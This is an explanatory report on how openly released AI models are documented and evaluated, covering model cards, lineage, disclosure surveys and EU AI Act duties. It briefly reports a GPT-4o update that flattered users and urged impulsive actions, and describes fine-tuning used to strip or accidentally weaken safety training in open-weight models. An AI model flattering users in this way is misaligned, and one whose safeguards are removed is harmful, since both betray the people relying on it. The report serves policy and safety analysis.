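# Model documentation and evaluation transparency for openly released AI models

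## What changes when a model's weights are released openly?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Together with the architecture, which is the design for combining them, they determine the model's output for any input. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Once a developer releases the weights openly, anyone with a copy can run, change and share the model, and the documents released with it may be the only information later users get from the developer.

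Open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on a general capability index as of 3 December 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts it at six to seven months.

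### What the holder of the weights can do

Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company published in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors. The resulting 60.8 GiB file holds 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory.

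Some open-weight models are harder to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, calls it impractical to run locally. Even at about four bits per parameter, its weights would fill about 18 of those 80 GB processors. Most people who want to use such a model will rent servers or use a company that hosts it.

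Anyone who has a model's weights can alter the model as well as run it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, adjusting its weights to suit a new task or style. Compression shrinks the file, either by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or by deleting weights that matter little (pruning). OpenAI itself quantized most of gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits per parameter; at 16 bits, a common precision, the file would be more than three times as large. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights.

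In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers to a great many questions. This does not strictly require the weights, since the answers can come from a closed model's API, though RedMonk points out that the practice can breach the closed developer's terms of service.

These operations can be applied in sequence. In a hypothetical chain of three models, Model A is an open-weight base model. A second company fine-tunes A, partly on text generated by a closed model, and publishes the result as Model B. A third party compresses B, merges the compressed copy with another model and uploads the result as Model C. B and C are derivatives of A, and their makers are downstream developers. A model's lineage is the record of the models and data used to make it. The closed model is part of B's lineage, and therefore C's, although neither B nor C contains any of its weights.

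### Open weights and open source

People often call models like A "open source", and usually they should not. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published an Open Source AI Definition, now at version 1.0. It rests on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, a developer must publish three things:

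- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same conditions apply to someone who offers only weights and calls them open source.

The data information requirement is a compromise. Some critics wanted the definition to require the release of all training data, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without it. The initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models trainable on open data alone and would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records. Developers must therefore share the data they legally can, say where to find or buy data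 that others hold, and describe the rest in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

Few well-known models meet this standard. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the definition requires. The same report mentions a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published weights, data and training code together. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's James Landay calls releasing weights without the other components "open distribution".

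It helps to think of a range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

1. fully closed;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access, where users can only type into the developer's interface;
4. access through an API, which may also allow some fine-tuning;
5. downloadable;
6. fully open.

Open-weight models sit at the fifth level because their developers hold back components such as the training data. The most complete open-source releases, which include those components, sit at the sixth. In a staged release, the developer moves a model along this range on a schedule. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Developers can lose control of the schedule, however. Stability AI planned to host its image model Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after twelve days.

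### The documents that come with a release

The model card is the document that someone downloading a model is most likely to see. It describes what the model is, how its developer made it, how it performs and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to a series of failures that were discovered only after companies had put models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats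 and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes cards for readers ranging from software developers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions. It acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and says that standardisation is unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading cards.

Today most people meet model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. There, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, a card is a text file called README.md. Its body is prose for people. At the top sits a header of labelled fields, which the site's software uses for search and for links between models. The header for Model C might read:

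```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model:
  - company-b/model-b
  - other-developer/other-model
base_model_relation: merge
---
```

A reader can use this header to trace C to B, and B's header to trace B to A. The header as filled in here omits the compression and the closed model that produced B's training text. The second gap is harder to fill because Hugging Face's listed relations are adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights), merge, quantized and finetune, with none for distillation. Uploaders also don't have to fill in the fields. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells them that a model card is recommended but not required.

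Other types of document are meant for different readers. A system card describes a whole product, including the model and the filters, monitoring and instructions around it, and is most useful to people judging that product's safety. OpenAI chose the term "model card" rather than "system card" for gpt-oss because other people would build the models into many different systems and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe. A technical report describes architecture, training and benchmark results for researchers who want to reproduce the work or build on it. An evaluation report records what testers ran, on which version, under what conditions and with what result. It is mainly for people who want to check the result, such as auditors or rival laboratories.

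In practice, model cards, technical reports and evaluation reports overlap. The gpt-oss model card is about thirty pages long, compared with two pages for a model card in 2018, and it includes much of the content of a technical report as well as several evaluation reports.

### What the developer can no longer do

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company found the problem after monitoring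 real use for two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

In August of that year, OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights and wrote in the model card that it would have no way to add further mitigations or revoke access after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. If those weights had had GPT-4o's fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working as before.

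Some people want this permanence. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found members who see irreversible release and removable safeguards as benefits. They have a point about stability, because nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. By contrast, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline in 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

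Because an open release is permanent, though, the developer's documentation has to be right from the first day. It must list the known faults and identify the exact version, so that the developer can specify which files a later warning concerns. Hugging Face lets a developer add a link from an old model's page to a newer version, but a person running an offline copy of A will not see it, and neither will a user of C who has never heard of A.

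The developer also loses control of the safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate from the model, so whoever runs the weights can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. The makers of Model B might weaken its safety training in the same way without knowing it.

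Open and closed models differ in degree here, since some closed developers also sell fine-tuning and face similar problems. But those developers can refuse a job or close an account. The developer of an open model can do neither, so it should state in the model card which safeguards are in the weights and which ran only on its own servers, and whether each safety score was measured with or without external filters. A score for the original model is weak evidence of how a modified version will behave, which is why OpenAI also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

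The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-4o through such monitoring. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three places where an open-weight model may run: a user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. A specialised host knows which models it serves and could agree to do some monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests getting adoption figures from such intermediaries, because they can count downloads and queries that the developer cannot.

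A developer can still publish an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, but it has little means of enforcing the policy because it can't see how people use the model. This makes the model card more important. The card must describe intended uses and known limits specifically enough for a stranger to act on, and it should give an address for reporting faults, because the developer may have no other way of hearing about them.

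### What outsiders can now do

Open release also gives outsiders direct access to the model's weights, which closed developers rarely provide. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and run tests that the developer never ran. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

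Yet much of what an outsider would want to know is not in the weights. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that a researcher has to compare a model with its training data to find out whether the model amplifies a bias in that data. Similarly, if the training data included benchmark questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, and an outsider who has only the weights cannot measure the overlap. So the documentation of an open-weight model has to include where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, and how the developer ran the tests whose scores it reports. If A's developer leaves this information out, the makers of B and C cannot recover it.

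## What do developers of open-weight models disclose now?

About a third of the public models on Hugging Face have no model card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the records of the site's 3.03 million public models in September 2026 and found a card file for 66.4% of them. The study checked only whether the file existed, so an almost empty card counts the same as OpenAI's thirty-page card for gpt-oss.

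Coverage has still improved. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found documentation for 21,902 models, or 39.62% of the total. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards in 2024. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' summary of that study, fewer than half of models had a card, and developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. Both counts date from when the site was much smaller. Newer surveys examine what the documents contain, mostly for widely used models.

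### The most downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and counted four things:

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related fields | 376 | 75.2% |
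| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

Popular models on Hugging Face do better than the rest on licences as well as model cards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form, though that is a stricter test than Chae's.

The use-policy figure would rise from 21.2% to 40.4% if it counted the usage policy on the website of Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Qwen model family makes up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the Qwen cards nor the licences refer to it. That seems right if the question is what a person learns from the card, since someone who downloads Qwen and reads everything that comes with it will not find out that the policy exists.

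The safety figure needs more caution. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a 2024 risk management profile by NIST, the US standards agency. The terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk were "CBRN", "capabilit\*", "chemi\*", "biolog\*", "radiolog\*", "nuclear", "weapon" and "danger\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. A card that advertises "improved coding capabilities" therefore counts as a match for this category. It also counts as a match for information security, whose terms include "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". These two categories had the most matches, at 256 and 288 models respectively.

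Other lists have the same weakness. "Environment\*", meant to catch environmental impacts, also matches instructions for setting up a Python environment. "Synthetic" is on the list for obscene and abusive content, so any mention of synthetic training data will match. The paper gives no rate of false matches, so the figure of 256 is weak evidence of how many developers considered weapons at all.

A card with no matches is more informative than a card with some. The 75.2% presumably comes from the same lists, since the paper describes no other way of detecting safety fields. If so, about a quarter of the most-downloaded open-weight models have documentation that contains none of more than seventy terms, including "bias", "harm", "security" and "privacy". Some of those cards may link to a technical report that covers safety, but it would be hard to describe a safety test on the card itself without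 using any of the terms. The 75.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these models whose cards describe a safety test.

Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, measured by the number of keywords. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the keywords, while Qwen cards had few.

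This result covers only the top 500 models, all of which are popular, so it can't show how they differ from the millions of others. Popularity probably does matter for whether a model has a card, since 99.6% of the top 500 have one, compared with 66.4% of all models on the site. Counting keywords is also a noisy way to measure depth, which makes any correlation look weaker.

### Comparing one card with another

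Developers put the same kind of information under different headings, so anyone comparing the intended uses of twenty models has to search for them in each card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) collected the section headings from 100 Hugging Face cards and from the documentation of five leading models, of which only Meta's Llama 4 has open weights. It found 947 different headings, or about nine per model. It then used software to group headings with similar wording, and found information about usage under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

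Section names vary so much that a program looking for a section called "Intended use" will report it missing from many cards that have the information under another name. Searching the full text for keywords can instead report information as present when it is missing, as the previous survey shows. For now, a sound comparison requires a person or a capable language model to read the cards.

Mamirov and colleagues also graded the 100 cards on whether they covered each of eleven topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% included the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, often only in passing. The researchers picked the cards for variety, not at random, so these percentages are rough.

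The machine-readable part of the documentation is even less complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) applied software that turns a model's Hugging Face metadata into an inventory of its components. Across 97,940 records, the average inventory scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. Model-card documentation was the weakest category, with an average coverage of 19.51%. Some of the missing information may well be in the cards as ordinary prose, which is useful to someone reading a card but not to a company that wants to screen thousands of models automatically.

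### What developers disclose about pretraining

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited what developers had disclosed about pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The audit used technical reports and other official documents to cover 41 releases from 17 model families. Twenty-seven of the releases had open weights only, while the other 14 also came with substantial access to training code and data. Each release earned one point for each of 24 requirements it met. The requirements came from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of AI companies led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

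The open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points, with none above 10, while the more open group averaged 16.07, with none below 14. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because access to code and data determined a release's group and also counted toward its score.

The scores for particular requirements are more useful. Of the 27 open-weight releases:

- 23 met the requirement on the size of the training data;
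- 14 explained the purpose of their data processing, but only six explained the techniques in enough detail;
- five met the requirement on how the developer acquired the data;
- two gave the mix of languages;
- none gave the mix of subject areas, enough detail to replicate the data, or the training code.

A reader of such documents will usually learn how much text a model was trained on, but very little about where it came from.

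A release could score zero on a requirement in this study even if its developer had disclosed some relevant information. For example, some developers reported the hours of processor time they had used, but without enough detail to meet the requirement on training compute. Only two of the 41 releases met that requirement.

Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Ten families had more than one release:

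| Family | Scores in order of release (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |

Across these 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Developers stopped meeting a requirement 38 times and started meeting one 28 times. They were especially likely to stop disclosing information about data processing and computing power.

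The total scores don't show every change in what developers disclose. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the sources of its training data and gave the proportion drawn from each. The Llama 2 report had no equivalent breakdown. With Llama 3.1, Meta disclosed more about how it processed the data, and the score rose from 6 to 8, but Meta still did not name the sources. OLMo, one of the most open model families, scored 17 twice in a row. Between the two scores, its developers began meeting three requirements and stopped meeting three others, including the one on how much computing power the final training run used.

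A loss means that neither the new documents nor any older ones they explicitly relied on met the requirement. It doesn't show that developers withdrew documents or meant to hide anything, and the older releases had also had more time to accumulate documentation. But the rule reflects the position of a downstream developer, who can't assume that the second version of Model A used the same data as the first just because the name is the same. Islam and Zaman would have carried the earlier credit forward if the new report had included one sentence saying that the data and filtering had not changed.

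OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did the first pass of their scoring. They both then checked every entry, but the second checker could see the earlier decisions, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The sample also over-represents well-documented models, since a release normally needed a technical report to be included. The typical open-weight model on Hugging Face would probably score below 5 points.

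### Open and closed developers

Developers who publish their weights also disclose more about everything else on average, but they are split on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the resources that went into a company's flagship model, the model itself and its use after release. Publishing the weights earns one point. This December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026.

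The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged about 50 points and the eight with closed ones about 35. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other three were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are far more widely known, and they averaged 30. According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Without IBM the open average drops to about 39. (To be fair to the open developers, the closed average also drops, to about 30, without its own best performer, Writer.)

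Open developers scored higher mainly on the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on monitoring after release, which includes having a process for reporting flaws and a channel for user feedback. This omission is serious because these developers depend on other people to report problems.

The mean score across all 13 companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and several of the rest had become stricter.

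The index covers one flagship model per company, so OpenAI's score is for o3 and Mistral's is for Medium 3, both closed models, although both companies have also published open-weight models. Companies that cooperate also tend to score higher. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta prepared their own reports, while the index team compiled the ones for Alibaba and DeepSeek from public sources. When the team sent out draft scores for comment, the replies raised the average by almost ten points. Cooperation doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since Meta cooperated and still scored in the bottom half.

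Scores like these also depend heavily on the questions. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index for Grok 3, the joint lowest score. Mamirov and colleagues, who used three language models to grade whatever documents a web search turned up, put xAI at about 80%. They graded newer documentation, and their scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, which xAI's newer model card covers at length. Their paper also describes the scheme inconsistently, with 23 subsections in the text and 36 in the table. The index is the better guide because people did the scoring and published a justification for each point.

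### What the surveys agree is missing

Disclosure is least complete for the overlap between training data and test questions. None of the 13 companies in the index met the requirement to measure and disclose it, and neither did any of the 41 releases in the pretraining study. Both studies used the same strict definition, so their results are less independent than they look. Under that definition, a developer that reports overlap for only a few selected benchmarks still gets a zero.

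Developers also say little about what is in the training data. In the index, eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the data's size, languages, subject areas, accessibility and replicability. Mozilla's finding on data recipes is consistent with this. The more open releases also have gaps. All 14 in the pretraining study came with enough information to replicate the data, but none stated the mix of languages clearly enough to earn the point for it. An outsider might be able to work out the mix from the data, at some expense.

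Chae and colleagues found that model cards often rely on general safety warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and omit what the developer tested and under what conditions the safeguards failed. Among the five open-weight companies in the index, only IBM and AI21 Labs tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

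Some of these gaps come more from uncertainty than from secrecy. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. The interviewees were often unsure what to report, whereas earlier research on conventional machine learning had found that developers generally knew what to write but lacked the time or support to do it. They doubted that the available benchmarks captured their models' abilities and risks, and they disagreed about whether the original developer or the people who adapt a model should document problems such as bias. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that telling developers to write more will not be enough.

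The surveys agree less about lineage. Seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed which other models theirs derived from. Chae and colleagues, who propose a new card template partly to address this problem, found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form how other models shaped theirs through generated training text, distillation or automated feedback. Suppose a closed model wrote part of Model B's training data. B's maker could publish a card with a link to Model A, an Apache licence and a sentence about possible bias, but no mention of the closed model. B would still count as having a card, a licence and safety-related fields.

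## Which laws require documentation of openly released models?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on documenting general-purpose models, but it exempts many openly released models from about half of them. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers whether or not they publish weights, and a second California law, on training data, has no size threshold. China's binding rules mostly concern AI services offered to the public, and it is unclear whether releasing weights counts as such a service.

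### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places its documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. Offering a download counts, wherever the developer is based, so a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco is a provider if people in the EU can download its model.

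A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with one billion parameters reaches that threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models are exceptions, whether they meet these criteria or not. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces these rules.

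Most of the three million models on Hugging Face probably fall outside the Act's definition or belong to people who only modified someone else's model. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, broadly when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the four main duties. A provider must:

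- (a) keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) and national authorities to request;
- (b) give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
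- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Only the summary has to be public. A person who downloads a model out of curiosity has no right to the documents in (a) or (b).

The Act lets providers demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Its transparency chapter, which Oliver and Bommasani chaired, comes with a template for the first two duties, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each field has tick boxes for who receives the answer:

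| What the developer records | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Names of the model and provider, release dates, any models it was fine-tuned from | AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers |
| Architecture, types of input and output, acceptable use policy, intended uses | AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers |
| Type of training data, its broad source (such as web crawling or user data), how the developer cleaned it | AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers |
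| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | Downstream developers |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a cryptographic hash of the file | AI Office, national authorities |
| Design of the model and its training, with reasons for the main choices | AI Office, national authorities |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data, including any models used to generate it | AI Office, national authorities |
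| Subjects, languages and regions in the data; checks for illegal content and bias | AI Office, national authorities |
| Energy used in training; computation needed to run the model | AI Office, national authorities |
| Amount of data, training time, training compute | AI Office in detail, national authorities more roughly |
| Number of parameters | AI Office exactly; national authorities and downstream developers as a range |

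Downstream developers should receive their part of the documentation without asking. Authorities must request theirs, state a legal basis and ask only for what they strictly need. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) also commits signatories to keeping each old version of the documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, and to normally answering downstream developers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days.

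The form works poorly for tracing a model's lineage. Suppose Model B's maker did count as a provider and filled it in. A would appear under "model dependencies", which covers models that B modifies or fine-tunes. The closed model that wrote some of B's training text would appear only under data selection, which downstream developers don't receive, so the maker of C would learn about A but not about the closed model.

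The form also has no field for evaluation results, although duty (a) mentions them. The reason seems to be the Act's list of required contents. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the section for all providers covers data, design, computing power and energy. Evaluation methods and results appear only in a second section, for systemic-risk models. A provider of an ordinary model could read Article 53 as requiring test results and the annex as not requiring them, and the code evidently follows the annex.

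### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts developers from duties (a) and (b) for a model they release under a free and open-source licence, if they make the weights, architecture and usage information public. A related provision exempts such developers outside the EU from appointing an EU representative. The model doesn't have to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, since the developer can keep the training code and data secret.

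The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- research-only or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistribution;
- an extra licence for products with more than a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Meta's Llama licences fail on the third point, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2 is harder to classify. It requires very large products to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow attribution requirements but not restrictions that depend on scale.

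The guidelines are also unclear about acceptable use policies. They first describe a qualifying licence as one with no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on similar terms. Later they allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as these terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A narrow ban on weapons development would probably be allowed, but a long list of uses the developer objects to might not be.

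The question doesn't arise for many popular models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, and someone would have to check those one by one.

The second condition is that nobody pays for access. Charging for commercial use counts as payment, and so does hosting the model only on a website with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts unless the developer needs it strictly for security. Developers may still sell optional extras, including support and premium versions. A company of any size can therefore publish weights for free, sell hosted access to the same model and still qualify.

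The last condition requires public "information on usage", which means at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means to integrate it into a product. In practice this is a short model card. A developer that uploads only the weights of a general-purpose model with an empty README does not meet this condition and must provide the full documentation.

The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required because, as the Commission concedes, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Developers must also still cooperate with the authorities.

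Models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and the harm that could spread from them, and a free licence reduces neither. The Commission counts a developer's safeguards toward managing the risk, but not as grounds for taking the model out of the category. That seems right, particularly for open weights, because later users may remove the safeguards.

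### Working out whether a model is over the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

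Suppose Model A has 50 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

A is at 90% of the threshold. If the licence and the other conditions are in order, its developer can use the exemption.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If A had 500 billion total parameters, using that number in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The guidelines define the formula with total parameters, but they offer it for dense models, where every parameter is active. For other designs they give a more general rule, which is to multiply the operations in each pass by the number of passes, which again means using active parameters.

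The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so the true figure for A could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer could make a reasonable estimate in good faith and still misjudge whether the model exceeds the threshold.

Besides pretraining, the total includes the compute the developer uses for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, including samples it discarded. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so A's developer would reach 10^25 operations by generating 10 trillion tokens of private training text with a model of A's size, even before training on any of it. If the developer merged A with another of its models, it would have to count the compute that went into both.

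When calculating training compute, the developer can leave out compute used for public synthetic data, safety tests and training the "parent" model used in distillation. A small model distilled from a very powerful one might therefore be far more capable than expected from its compute total. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

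OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. The Commission's worked example for the H100 assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, gpt-oss-120b took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold for the presumption, though generating private synthetic data could add to the total. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the threshold.

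Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the threshold. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a commentary on Chinese models in Europe, equates the threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters. However, training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while training a 40-billion-parameter model on 45 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

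A developer is supposed to make this estimate before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception and not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

### What systemic-risk developers must add

The developer of an open-weight model above the threshold must meet all four duties in Article 53 and four more in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

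The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice turns these duties into two main documents. One is a framework that sets out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The other is a report to the AI Office on each model, covering the risks the company found, its evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also agree to publish summaries of both documents where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see less than the AI Office does.

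Parts of the chapter apply differently to open releases. Safeguards have to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and the developer has to take its release strategy into account. The commitment to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer makes them available for download.

Other duties are harder to apply to open weights. A developer that can't monitor use will struggle to report incidents, and the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall, but that won't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

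### The 2026 amendments and the first months of enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Article 53, so the exemption is unchanged.

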